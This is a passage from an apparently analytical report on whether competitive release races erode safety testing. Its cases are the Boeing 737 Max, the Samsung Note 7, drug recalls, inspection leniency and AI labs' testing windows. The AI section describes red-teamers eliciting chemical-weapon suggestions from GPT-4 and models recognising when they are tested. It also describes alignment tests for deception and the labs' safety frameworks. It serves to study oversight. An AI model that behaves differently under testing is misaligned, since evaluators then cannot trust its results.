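In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its existing A320 with more efficient engines. Boeing had been planning to replace its competing plane, the 737, with an entirely new design. In July 2011, American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets, including 130 A320neos. It also agreed to buy 100 re-engined 737s if Boeing decided to make them. Boeing's board approved the plane, the 737 Max, the following month.

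The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher on the wing. This could make the nose rise too far in some manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

MCAS originally activated only when a sensor measured a high angle between the wing and the oncoming air and the g-force was also high. In 2016, Boeing extended the system to low speeds, where g-forces are lower, and dropped the g-force condition. It also increased how far MCAS could move the tail at one time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The plane had two angle sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

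This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

The most detailed account of the plane's development is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The staff spent 18 months on it, conducted two dozen official interviews and received an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own documents and is useful even to readers who disagree with the committee's conclusions.

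Those documents show that some people at Boeing knew about the danger years before the crashes. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as "catastrophic". But Boeing kept assuming that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether the failure of one sensor could trigger MCAS. The version of MCAS that Boeing was putting on a military tanker compared readings from two sensors.

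Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the Max after a short computer course, because simulator training is expensive for airlines. In 2011, it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more demanding certification and training. Boeing later got the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, without telling the FAA staff responsible for training that the system had become more powerful.

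The pilots of the Lion Air plane had therefore never heard of the system they were trying to counteract. A simulator session on a false activation might have helped them. It might also have shown Boeing and the FAA, before the plane carried any passengers, that ordinary pilots couldn't respond as quickly as Boeing assumed.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential "undue pressure". JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the main factors the committee identified, including production pressures, faulty design assumptions and a culture of concealment.

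Boeing and the FAA suggested that the plane's certification had complied with the rules. The House committee took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate, since two planes of a compliant model had crashed in less than five months.

As with the DC-10, the FAA let the Max keep flying after the first accident. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that without a fix the Max could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Boeing was already working on new software, but the second crash came before it was ready.

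More time would have helped only if Boeing had used it to act on what it already knew. Boeing's later fix made MCAS compare both sensors and limited it to one activation each time they detected a high angle of attack. Boeing could have included both changes in the original design.

### The Galaxy Note 7

Samsung began selling the Galaxy Note 7 on 19 August 2016, four weeks before Apple's iPhone 7 went on sale. Some of the phones soon caught fire. Samsung announced a recall of 2.5 million phones on 2 September, blamed the batteries and supplied replacements with batteries from another company. Some of the replacements also caught fire, and Samsung stopped making the Note 7 in October.

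Samsung assigned 700 staff to find the cause of the Note 7 fires. They tested 200,000 phones and 30,000 separate batteries, according to The Next Web's *Samsung blames Note 7 fires on two battery issues* (2017). The first supplier's batteries had too little space in one corner, which bent the electrodes and could cause a short circuit. In the second supplier's batteries, welding defects could pierce the layer that separated the electrodes. Three outside firms also investigated, and their representatives joined Samsung when it announced the results (Samsung, 2017).

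Nothing in the published findings suggests that Samsung knew about either fault before it released the phones. A few more weeks of ordinary testing probably wouldn't have revealed the first one. When Samsung announced the recall, it estimated that about 24 phones in every million were faulty. At that rate, a test of 1,000 phones would have had only a 2.4% chance of including a faulty one. To have a 90% chance, Samsung would have needed to test about 96,000.

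X-rays or dissection would have been more useful because they can reveal a bent electrode without waiting for a fire. They would have been especially useful if many more batteries had visible damage than caught fire. After the recall, Samsung introduced an eight-point battery check that included X-rays. Samsung had certified the Note 7's batteries in its own laboratory, whereas its main competitors used outside ones, but an outside laboratory running the same standard tests could easily have missed the faults too.

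The failed recall is better evidence of haste than the original launch. By September, Samsung knew its phones could catch fire, but it put replacements on sale the same month. It had identified a real fault in the first supplier's batteries and seems to have assumed the second supplier's were safe. Checking this assumption properly would have left customers without a phone for longer, just as the iPhone 7 was going on sale.

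### How much did the races matter?

The rivals' products did not have the same disasters. No L-1011 crashed because it lost a cargo door, the A320neo had nothing like the MCAS crashes, and Apple didn't have to recall the iPhone 7 for battery fires. A race therefore doesn't make a disaster inevitable. But these comparisons are weak evidence of whether races make disasters more likely. If a race tripled each product's risk of disaster from 1% to 3%, the chance that all three rival products avoided one would fall only from 97% to 91%.

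The rivals also differed in ways unrelated to how carefully they tested. The A320 stood higher off the ground than the 737, so Airbus had more room for large engines. Lockheed may have been partly lucky. In 1975, the FAA ordered stronger protection against floor collapse on its L-1011, as well as on the DC-10, the 747 and the Airbus A300, which suggests that the weakness was common to wide-body planes.

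Lockheed gave the L-1011 four independent hydraulic systems, while McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 had three. One of Lockheed's four also had a valve that could stop a leak near the tail engine. A DC-10 crashed in 1989 after an engine broke apart and disabled all three systems. Fielder thinks McDonnell Douglas might have fitted a similar valve if it had faced less competition. That may be true, but Lockheed fitted one under the same competition, so McDonnell Douglas's own design choices must also have mattered.

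The DC-10 case gives the strongest evidence that competition affected how a firm responded to a known danger. The market seemed too small for both the DC-10 and Lockheed's rival plane, and in 1972 bad publicity could have given Lockheed a lasting advantage. This would explain why McDonnell Douglas preferred private bulletins to a public order, but it is an inference from the company's situation. Time reported in 1974 that the company had given no official explanation, and the magazine suggested only that it may have wanted to avoid bad publicity.

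A similar failure can happen without a release race. In 1989, when the 747 had been in service for 19 years, one lost a cargo door after leaving Honolulu, and nine passengers died. The NTSB partly blamed Boeing and the FAA for responding too slowly to a similar incident two years earlier. Manufacturers and regulators may therefore be slow to order expensive repairs whether or not a rival has just released a competing product.

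The race with Airbus most clearly affected Boeing's choice of design for the 737 Max. Boeing gave up its plans for a new plane within weeks of learning that American Airlines would buy from Airbus, because a new design would have taken years longer. Its engineers then had to fit large engines to an airframe from the 1960s. Without that decision, the plane probably wouldn't have had MCAS, but the decision didn't force them to rely on one sensor or to hide MCAS from pilots.

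There is also evidence of time pressure after 2011. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and the committee wrote that schedule pressure was "visible to all Boeing employees" on the programme, as Airline Weekly reported. But Boeing delivered the first Max in May 2017, several months ahead of its original schedule. It could have spent those months on MCAS and still kept its promises to customers.

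The pressure to avoid simulator training came mainly from price competition. Even if releasing first had brought no advantage, airlines would still have preferred a plane that was cheaper to train pilots for, so Boeing would have had nearly the same reason to play down MCAS. A regulator that required simulator training for both manufacturers' new planes would have reduced this pressure.

Culture and delegated oversight explain why the warnings had so little effect. AirInsight (2020) summarises the committee's finding that Boeing dismissed or inadequately addressed its own employees' concerns about MCAS. An engineer who depends on the company for promotion may find it hard to delay its most important product, even when acting for the FAA. But the race could also have contributed. A secretive culture might do little harm at a company under little time pressure, because its engineers would have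 time to find and correct their mistakes.

The evidence that a race caused the Note 7 fires is weak. *Samsung's Official Note7 Investigation Concludes Battery Was the Cause of Fires* (MacRumors, 2017) mentions rumours that Samsung had pushed suppliers to meet tighter deadlines to beat the iPhone 7. But the Note 7 arrived only two days earlier in the year than the previous Note, which Samsung had released in the United States on 21 August 2015, so the company may have been hurrying to meet its usual annual deadline. An engineering error explains the first battery fault well enough, and a manufacturing error explains the second.

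McDonnell Douglas got its plane into service before Lockheed, and Samsung launched its phone before Apple, while Boeing was trying to catch up with Airbus. The three cases therefore don't support a simple rule that the firm behind in a race is the one that cuts corners. The experiment with paid players also gave reason to doubt that rule.

In both aircraft cases, tests revealed the danger early enough for the manufacturer to fix it. More time for testing would not prevent such failures unless someone had the authority and a reason to delay the product.

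### What the failures cost

The financial cost was largest for Boeing. In January 2020, with the Max still grounded, the company estimated the cost at more than $18 billion, including compensation to airlines and higher production costs. A year later, it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Part of the settlement also compensated airlines, so the two figures partly overlap.

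Samsung estimated that the Note 7 would reduce its operating profit by about 6.1 trillion won, or more than $5 billion, over three quarters. But its operating profit for 2016 was about 29 trillion won, higher than the year before, largely because its chip business did well. A smaller company that made only phones might not have survived a loss that size.

The cost to McDonnell Douglas is harder to estimate, but losing the race could well have been more expensive than the Paris crash. The first two families to sue after the crash asked for $10 million, and many more lawsuits followed. The company also had to pay for modifications, and it lost sales. It had made a profit of $129.5 million in 1973, according to Time. McDonnell Douglas still beat Lockheed, building 446 DC-10s, including 60 military tankers. Lockheed sold 250 L-1011s, about half as many as it needed to break even, and left the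 airliner business.

The prospect of such losses didn't prevent the failures, partly because the cost of caution was immediate and certain, while a disaster seemed unlikely. Southwest's first order was for 150 Max planes, so the promised discount would have cost Boeing $150 million if pilots had needed simulator training. If a manager thought a disaster would cost $20 billion, then on those two figures alone, avoiding the training would have seemed worthwhile unless it raised the chance of a disaster by more than 0.75 percentage points. A manager who believed pilots would recognise the problem within four seconds would have put the added risk far below that.

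Once a product is on sale, fear of liability and reputational damage can discourage a firm from disclosing a defect it has found. Convair's managers worried that warning McDonnell Douglas would make them liable for the repairs. For McDonnell Douglas, a public order to fix the door would have hurt sales immediately, while a quiet fix might have prevented an accident without losing any customers.

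## Evidence from markets where buyers cannot see quality

A quiet fix protects sales only if customers don't find out about the defect. Airline passengers hear about crashes, and phone owners notice fires, but buyers of many other products never learn that the maker took a shortcut. Patients comparing two generic drugs (copies of drugs whose patents have expired) can judge visible quality, such as which pill is easier to swallow, but not hidden quality, such as purity, which can suffer if a factory doesn't clean its equipment properly.

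If competition rewards only what customers notice, it should improve visible quality and may reduce hidden quality, since hidden quality costs money but doesn't attract customers. The best evidence comes from generic drugs, imported goods and vehicle inspection. Firms in these markets mostly compete to sell existing products rather than to release new ones first.

### Recalls of generic drugs

Since the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, a company has been able to sell a generic drug in the United States without repeating the original maker's clinical trials, as long as it shows that its version is equivalent. It can't change what is in the drug, but it has a lot of freedom over how to make it. For example, FDA rules require a manufacturer to train its employees but don't specify how rigorously. A company that needs to cut prices can therefore save money on training without changing the approved formula.

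*Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry* (Ball, Shah and Wowak, 2018) tests whether competition affects manufacturing quality. It measures competition using the Orange Book, the FDA's list of approved drugs, which shows whether each drug was approved as an original or a generic. Competition rises as more generics enter the market. The paper compares this measure with 939 recalls at 64 firms between 2002 and 2014.

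Severe drug recalls were more common where competition was greater, while minor ones were less common. The severe group includes the FDA's Class 1 and Class 2 recalls, for defects that can cause death or medically reversible harm (Roddel, 2018, *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry may put patients at serious health risk*). The minor group consists of Class 3 recalls, for problems such as small labelling mistakes. Managers have little choice about recalling a drug that might kill someone, but they can easily decide that a labelling mistake isn't worth a recall.

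The fall in minor recalls suggests under-reporting because manufacturers have more discretion over minor recalls than severe ones. Suppose a manufacturer has 10 severe defects and 40 minor ones a year, and recalls all of the severe ones and 32 of the minor ones. New rivals then force it to cut costs, and both kinds of defect rise by 20%, to 12 and 48. If it now recalls only half of the minor defects, severe recalls rise from 10 to 12 while minor recalls fall from 32 to 24. Total recalls fall from 42 to 36, so someone who looked only at the total would conclude that quality had improved.

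Competition might have reduced labelling mistakes themselves, not just the reporting of them, perhaps because pharmacists notice mistakes and complain. A record of minor defects that didn't depend on managers' decisions would make it easier to tell. Severe recalls are harder to avoid than minor ones, but managers can still avoid them because the FDA rarely forces a recall of any kind. If managers under pressure hid some severe defects too, the true increase in those defects was larger than the increase in recalls.

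The link between competition and severe recalls doesn't prove that competition caused the defects. Manufacturers are more likely to enter the market for a widely used drug, and defects in popular products are easier to discover. Some drugs may also be harder to make for reasons unrelated to the number of manufacturers. Recalls could even increase competition by creating shortages that attract new firms. A stronger test would follow the same drug as rivals entered the market for reasons unrelated to its quality.

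A later study of generics avoided the problem of managers' discretion by using reports of serious adverse events, which come from outside the firm. In the study, which Ball described in his 2025 *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, he and his colleagues matched drugs with the same active ingredient, dosage form and route of administration. The drugs made in India had over 50% more serious adverse events than those made in the United States. The Kelley School of Business, where Ball teaches, reported that the difference came from older generics.

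Ball thinks this is because older generics have lower profit margins, so their makers have more reason to cut costs. That fits the 2018 result, but Ball's study compared countries, not levels of competition. It also relies on people filing reports, which many never do. Ball argues that the missing reports should be spread randomly across both countries' drugs, which is plausible but hard to check.

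### What drug buyers do notice

Ball's testimony that virtually nobody in the supply chain can tell a good generic from a bad one is probably too strong. Most generics reach patients through purchasing groups formed by wholesalers and pharmacies. *In Defense of the Middleman* (Ishitani, 2025) found that these groups' purchases of a drug fell by 60% after a recall announcement, and that the effect lasted for up to ten years.

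By contrast, a failed factory inspection had little effect on purchases, even though it can also indicate a danger to patients. Ishitani attributes this to the purchasing groups worrying mainly about supply interruptions. A recall removes stock and predicts further recalls, while a factory that fails an inspection may keep delivering. The groups therefore respond to the part of quality that affects their own business.

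Ishitani estimates that these buyers increase the share of high-quality drugs by 27% and will pay 2% more for a 10% lower probability of future recalls. So competition can reward some hidden quality if an informed buyer chooses on the patient's behalf. But "high-quality" here means that nobody has recalled the drug. A manufacturer can meet that standard by making better drugs or by not announcing defects, and the prospect of losing 60% of its sales is a reason to do either.

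Even inspectors may not see a factory as it normally runs. The FDA has traditionally given drug factories in India weeks or months of notice, but it recently tried unannounced inspections there. Ball told the Senate that, at the same factories, the odds of getting the worst grade were nearly 250% higher in unannounced inspections. If 10% of the earlier inspections had led to that grade, about 28% of the unannounced ones would have. Some of the increase could reflect other changes between the two periods, but a month's warning does give a factory manager time to tidy up.

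### Tariff cuts and product quality

Tariff cuts provide better evidence of cause and effect. *The Impact of Foreign Competition on Domestic Firms' Product Quality* (Lam, Ding and Dong, 2022) uses large US tariff cuts as a natural experiment, comparing changes in quality at American firms that faced new foreign competition with changes at firms that didn't. Quality fell at the exposed firms relative to the others.

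This agrees with the drug study. The fall was smaller at firms that had spare resources, spent heavily on research and development, or sold distinctive products instead of competing on low costs. One would expect these firms to cope best with falling prices. A manufacturer with no slack has to find savings somewhere, and quality control may be one of the few costs it can cut quickly. The result also fits the earlier reputation example, in which a firm with many rivals earned too little to make its reputation worth protecting.

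*More Competition, Better Products* (Davison, 2025) also used large tariff cuts, and found that firms responded to foreign competition by patenting more new products. On average, competition had no effect on patents for production processes. Both studies could be right despite the apparent contradiction, because a patent shows that a product is new, not that the factory makes it reliably. A toaster company could respond to imports by adding a new timer and buying cheaper wiring, which would increase its patents while making its toasters more dangerous.

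Customers don't usually see what firms spend on workers' safety either. In a summary of research on US manufacturers, Fox School of Business (2025) reports that Chinese import competition raised injury rates and reduced investment in safety. The effects were weaker in firms with more distinctive products, in more concentrated markets and where unions had more bargaining power. However, the broader study of corporate misconduct described earlier found that firms facing a greater competitive threat had better worker safety practices. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the kind of competition matters. Cheap imports put direct pressure on costs, while a threat from a similar rival may give a firm more reason to protect its reputation.

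The tariff study's main result is about product quality in general, so it can't show that competition harms only hidden quality. Vehicle inspection shows the difference between hidden and visible quality more clearly.

### Emissions tests in New York

New York State requires drivers to have their cars' emissions tested at private garages. The state fixes the price, which was about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere at the time of the study in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013). Garages therefore couldn't compete by charging less. They could offer shorter queues or a cleaner waiting room, but most drivers wanted a pass.

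When a station failed a car, the car's owner was 11% less likely to return the following year. The station risked losing service and repair work as well as the test fee. By one estimate, servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost over $2,200 a year.

Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. They counted how many other stations were within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) of each one, and adjusted for the car's make, model, age and mileage, as well as the neighbourhood and year. Each extra station nearby raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. The average pass rate was 93%, so with each extra station, roughly one in 80 cars that would otherwise have failed got a pass.

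The effect was larger where cheating was easier. The test reads fault codes stored in the car's computer, which a mechanic can erase by disconnecting the battery. The computer must then repeat its checks while someone drives the car, and until it finishes, some of its "readiness indicators" show incomplete checks. The rules allowed two incomplete indicators for cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one for newer cars, so it was easier to erase an older car's codes and get it to pass before the fault reappeared.

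| Cars or stations | Change in pass rate for each extra nearby station (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Model years 1996–2000 | +0.25 |
| Model year 2001 or newer | About 0 |
| Established stations | +0.07 |
| Stations open for a year or less | +0.29 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | −0.06 (not statistically significant) |

The difference between older and newer cars is good evidence that competition led to cheating and not just to better repairs. It isn't conclusive, because older cars fail more often and so give a lenient station more opportunities to cheat. Comparing only 2000 and 2001 models would have been a stronger test. The result for luxury cars also fits this explanation, since their owners were less likely to switch stations.

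New stations responded most strongly to rivals, but Bennett and colleagues' figures cast doubt on their conclusion that these stations led the race to the bottom. With no rivals nearby, a new station's pass rate was 0.96 points lower than an established station's. Each rival narrowed that gap by 0.22 points, so closing it would have taken more than four rivals, and the average station had 1.6. In a typical location, new stations were therefore still stricter than established ones.

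The researchers also looked at 442 stations that tested only their owners' vehicles, such as those of a university or a police department. These stations had no customers to lose, so nearby rivals shouldn't have affected their pass rate. But the estimates imply that it fell by about 0.8 points for each extra station nearby. Something else about crowded areas, such as harder driving, must have affected these vehicles. If it also lowered other cars' pass rates, the real effect of competition could be larger than the estimate.

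Even so, the effect looks small. Bennett and colleagues estimate that nearby competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes in four years, or about 0.14% of all tests. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that stations fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. If those rates applied here, the extra passes would be 2% to 8% of all fraudulent passes. This comparison is rough because the earlier studies covered an older test that was easier to manipulate. Drivers can also travel further than two blocks, so a station with no close neighbours still has competitors. The first nearby rival seems to have had about three times the average effect.

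Bennett and colleagues estimate that the extra pollution was equivalent to a million more cars on the road. This is probably too high because it assumes that every wrongly passed car was among the dirtiest 1%, even though the new test can detect a fault before it becomes severe.

### The same pattern in Sweden

Bennett and colleagues acknowledge they can't be certain competition caused the leniency, because stations choose where to open. Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, addressed this problem with instrumental variables, the method Hill and Stein used with human proteins. They studied 22.5 million roadworthiness tests in Sweden between 2010 and 2015 and also found that stations facing more competition were more lenient.

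Sweden is also a useful check because the leniency occurred despite heavy regulation of the inspection market, including rules designed to discourage this sort of cheating. It occurred even though drivers have a personal reason to want an honest roadworthiness test, since bad brakes could kill the people in the car.

Competition also had benefits that drivers could see. *Essays on competition and consumer choice* (Habte, 2018) found that Swedish inspection stations stayed open longer when they faced more competition. After Sweden ended the state monopoly on inspections, the average driver gained about 100 kronor from having stations closer to home. A survey of satisfied customers would have made the reform look like a complete success because it would have missed the people who later shared the road with cars that should have failed inspection.

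### Competition among makers and among testers

Competition reduced hidden quality in both the generic drug and vehicle inspection studies, but for different reasons. Patients would choose pure drugs if they could identify them, whereas drivers with dirty engines want to pass the emissions test even if the result is false.

Better information should therefore help when makers compete. Ball and his colleagues tested this by asking thousands of people, including pharmacists, to choose between hypothetical generic drugs labelled with a country and a quality rating. Participants preferred a five-star drug from India or China to a three-star drug from the United States or Canada. People don't always shop as they do in experiments, but the result suggests they would use a rating if they had one. Somebody would still have to measure quality accurately, and a company could profit from influencing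 the ratings.

Giving customers more information could make competition among testers more harmful. If New York had published each station's pass rate, drivers with faulty cars would have known which stations were most likely to pass them. The same problem can arise with auditors paid by the firms they inspect. Making the test harder to cheat seems more promising, since competition had almost no effect on test results for cars allowed only one incomplete indicator.

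Information about quality also influences buyers less when the harm falls on other people. Volkswagen fitted cars with devices that detected emissions tests and changed how the car behaved during them. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition among carmakers to more cheating of this kind. This evidence concerns manufacturers rather than testers, but it is relevant because most of the exhaust harms people other than the driver. A buyer who learned that a car polluted more than its official figures showed might still buy it if it was cheap and powerful.

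According to the economic studies that Ball and colleagues review, competition improves quality when the government fixes prices, but can improve or worsen it when firms set their own. In New York, where prices were fixed, competing stations gave drivers more of what they wanted, but the tests got worse. Fixed prices lead firms to compete on the quality that customers value, which helps the public only if customers value what the public needs.

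### How much this says about release races

Most of this evidence concerns price competition or competition for repeat customers, and none of the studies measured whether a firm shortened its testing to beat a rival to market.

Hidden quality could matter a great deal in a release race, because everyone can see which firm released first but few people can see how long it tested. Liability might restrain a firm that skipped tests, but injured people have to know which product harmed them before they can sue, and that is much easier when a phone catches fire than when a pill is impure.

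Generic drugs could provide a direct test, because their makers sometimes race too. The first company to apply to sell a generic while challenging the original drug's patents can get 180 days without competition from other generics. Researchers could compare the later safety records of companies that narrowly won and narrowly lost this reward. If larger rewards also lead both winners and losers to prepare their factories less carefully, drugs with a large reward should have more manufacturing defects than similar drugs with a small one.

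## Testing time and release decisions at AI labs

The release dates of AI models are public, but few people outside a lab know how long it tested a model before release. Most of the public evidence comes from the labs' own statements or from testers, who are often anonymous. Neither source is neutral, because labs want their testing to look thorough and testers who talk to journalists are probably less satisfied than those who don't. Dated records from outsiders would be better evidence, but very few exist.

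### Reported testing windows

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had a "red team" of outside experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour from it. The Financial Times (2023) reported that they worked over six months. One member, Andrew White, got GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. After he connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, it also found a place to make the compound. OpenAI used these findings to block such answers before release.

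In April 2025, the same newspaper reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to test its models. The story's eight sources, who were familiar with the matter, also described fewer resources and less thorough tests, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One current tester called the change "reckless" (City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies the model as o3 and says OpenAI was trying to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. These articles all retell one newspaper story, so they count as one piece of evidence.

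Windows Central reported that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities surfaced only two months into testing. Testers of later models who had only a few days would have missed similar capabilities, unless they had become much quicker at finding them.

In July 2026, some testers said they were getting far less time before release, sometimes days instead of weeks (Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). The table also includes two longer periods for Anthropic's Claude models, both mentioned earlier in this report.

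| Model or testers | Reported time | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | About six months | Press report on the outside testers |
| Some OpenAI models, April 2025 | Days, sometimes less than a week | Anonymous testimony |
| Some outside testers, July 2026 | Days instead of weeks | Testimony |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | At least five weeks from first internal use to limited release | The lab's own statement |
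| Claude Mythos 5.2, 2026 | Almost seven weeks from METR's observations of an early snapshot to release | An outside tester's dates |

The rows measure different things, so they don't form a trend. The first concerns one outside team, the second includes OpenAI's own staff, and the third doesn't identify the labs. The 2026 complaints were about losing weeks of testing, which couldn't have happened where testing windows were already down to days. Either those complaints concern other labs, or some windows had grown since 2025.

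The testimony is still reasonably good evidence that some testers had much less time than GPT-4's testers did. Two groups said so, 15 months apart, and OpenAI defended its methods in its reply to the first report.

### How much automated testing explains

OpenAI said it was still prioritising safety, through automated tools and tests of near-final models. A spokesperson told Obsolete, an AI newsletter, that its practices remained rigorous. The newsletter pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, which left outsiders little way to check.

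Four days after the newspaper story, OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and has built automated evaluations to keep up.

Automation can shorten testing without weakening it. Suppose 50 experts each spend 40 hours trying to misuse a model, and organising this takes six months. If the lab turns their best questions into an automated test, it can run that test on the next model overnight instead of spending another six months. The lab loses only the new questions that experts would have written for that model.

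But those new questions could be the important ones. White's finding came from connecting GPT-4 to other tools, and an automated test would have caught it only if somebody had thought of that combination beforehand.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires automated evaluations for every model it covers. An internal Safety Advisory Group can also request "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming and laboratory studies, to validate the automated results when it needs more evidence. If a model's automated scores stay below preset levels, the group can skip the deep dives. OpenAI's promise to bring in outside evaluators applies only if the company decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible".

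Anthropic's experience with biological risks suggests that quick tests are no longer enough. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models pass most of the quick, easy tests it can run, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but that passing them doesn't prove the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

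Automation and smaller changes from one model to the next probably explain some of the fall in testing time. They don't explain why testers reported fewer resources and less thorough work. Testing near-final models lets testers start earlier, but the lab may change the model after they finish.

### The pace of releases in autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, the leading labs were releasing models within days of one another. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Google DeepMind followed with Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, counted it as Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks.

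A lab that released models at Google DeepMind's pace and tested each for six months would have about 15 in testing at once. No lab is likely to do this, but it may not be necessary, because models released close together often have much in common. OpenAI's framework ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model derived from one below its "High" danger threshold, unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. Frequent releases therefore don't show whether a lab tests each family of models carefully or tests everything carelessly.

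The pace of releases affects how much a lab gains by being first. If rivals release a better model every few weeks, a lab that spends an extra month on testing may never hold the lead. But a lead that lasts only a few weeks is worth less, unless customers who switch during that time tend to stay.

### Testers depend on the labs' goodwill

Automation doesn't solve some of the problems outside testers face. Axios reported that they often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage. If a thorough test needs 100,000 requests and the cap is 10,000 a day, the test takes ten days no matter how efficiently the testers work. Testers given five days could finish only half of it.

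Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said testers get short windows and limited access because labs let them in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. A tester who complains openly may lose access to the next model, so public complaints could understate the problem, and a lack of complaints about a lab doesn't mean it treats testers well.

Some problems would weaken safety testing even if only one lab existed. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and good tests are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said a client had asked for a harder hacking test based on unpublished software flaws. A single flaw of this kind can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

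More time just before release might not have prevented the most serious recent incident, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Outside testers often used to get only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of that version couldn't have caught a problem that arose much earlier. Apollo is a testing organisation that wants deeper access, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the order of events supports the argument.

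Labs have begun to offer independent evaluators more access. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Anthropic pledged to give them the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed with the same pledge on 12 September. This is a small example of rivalry leading a lab to promise more care. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

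Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying models during training and internal use as well as during evaluations. OpenAI has agreed to let them publicly explain the limits of their work (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception.

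Four months is far longer than a few days before a launch. But the access is much more restricted than Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, welcomed the choice of testers but thought the pilot fell short of the pledge. OpenAI decides whom to admit and on what terms, so the testers still depend on its goodwill.

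### Rivals in the labs' safety frameworks

The labs also mention competition in their written policies. These policies cover safeguards and pauses rather than the length of tests, but they don't depend on anonymous sources.

OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information showing that they are.

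Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism, including from Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks.

The clause has some logic. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 100 people from planning a cyberattack, but 95 of them switch to a rival's unprotected model. The safeguards then prevent only five attacks, so removing them would seem to do little harm. But if several labs reason this way, attackers will have several unprotected models. Even if the first rival then added safeguards, hardly anyone would be safer. A rule that each lab must be slightly more careful than the least careful one also lets that lab set the standard for all of them.

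Rivals also affect ordinary decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the risk already present from other companies' models. The framework lists this as a routine consideration, without the special conditions attached to the better-known clause.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* separated what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The first version, from 2023, said the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer.

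Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem. If one lab paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful labs would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for. It also gave reasons unrelated to rivals, saying that it had trouble telling whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible without government help. According to Firstpost, the company's statement to Business Insider cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

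Anthropic's new policy includes some promises to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, which the company defines for now as ones that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
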